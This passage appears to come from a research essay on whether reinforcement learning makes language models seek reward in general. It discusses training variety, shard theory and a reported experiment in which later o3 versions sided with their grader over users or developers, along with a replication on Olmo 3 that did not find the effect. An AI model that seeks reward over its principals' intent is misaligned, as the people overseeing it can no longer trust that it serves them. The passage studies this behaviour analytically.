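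Variety in training might favor a general motive to seek reward over tricks that each work in only one environment. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds in a single environment, a trick that works there can earn reward in every round, and so can the general motive. If the 1,000 rounds are split equally among 50 environments, each trick can earn reward in only 20 rounds, while the general motive can still earn it in all of them. *Physics of RL* similarly finds in a toy model that enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

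This counts against the inference from people to machines, because a single motive that covers every situation would make a system more like a maximizer. It also challenges shard theory, in which learning from varied situations leaves many separate values. Yet each person encounters extremely varied situations while growing up and ends up with both kinds of motive. People want money and approval almost everywhere, but they also have habits that a single cue sets off.

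Whether a system can tell its environments apart may explain part of the difference. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* agrees that training tends to favour simple circuits that are useful in every environment. But when the environments are easy to distinguish and the system has little need to share circuits between them, it may learn a different policy for each. Such a system could behave like a coalition, with its surroundings determining which policy controls its behaviour.

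The evidence that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is also mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce one general motive.
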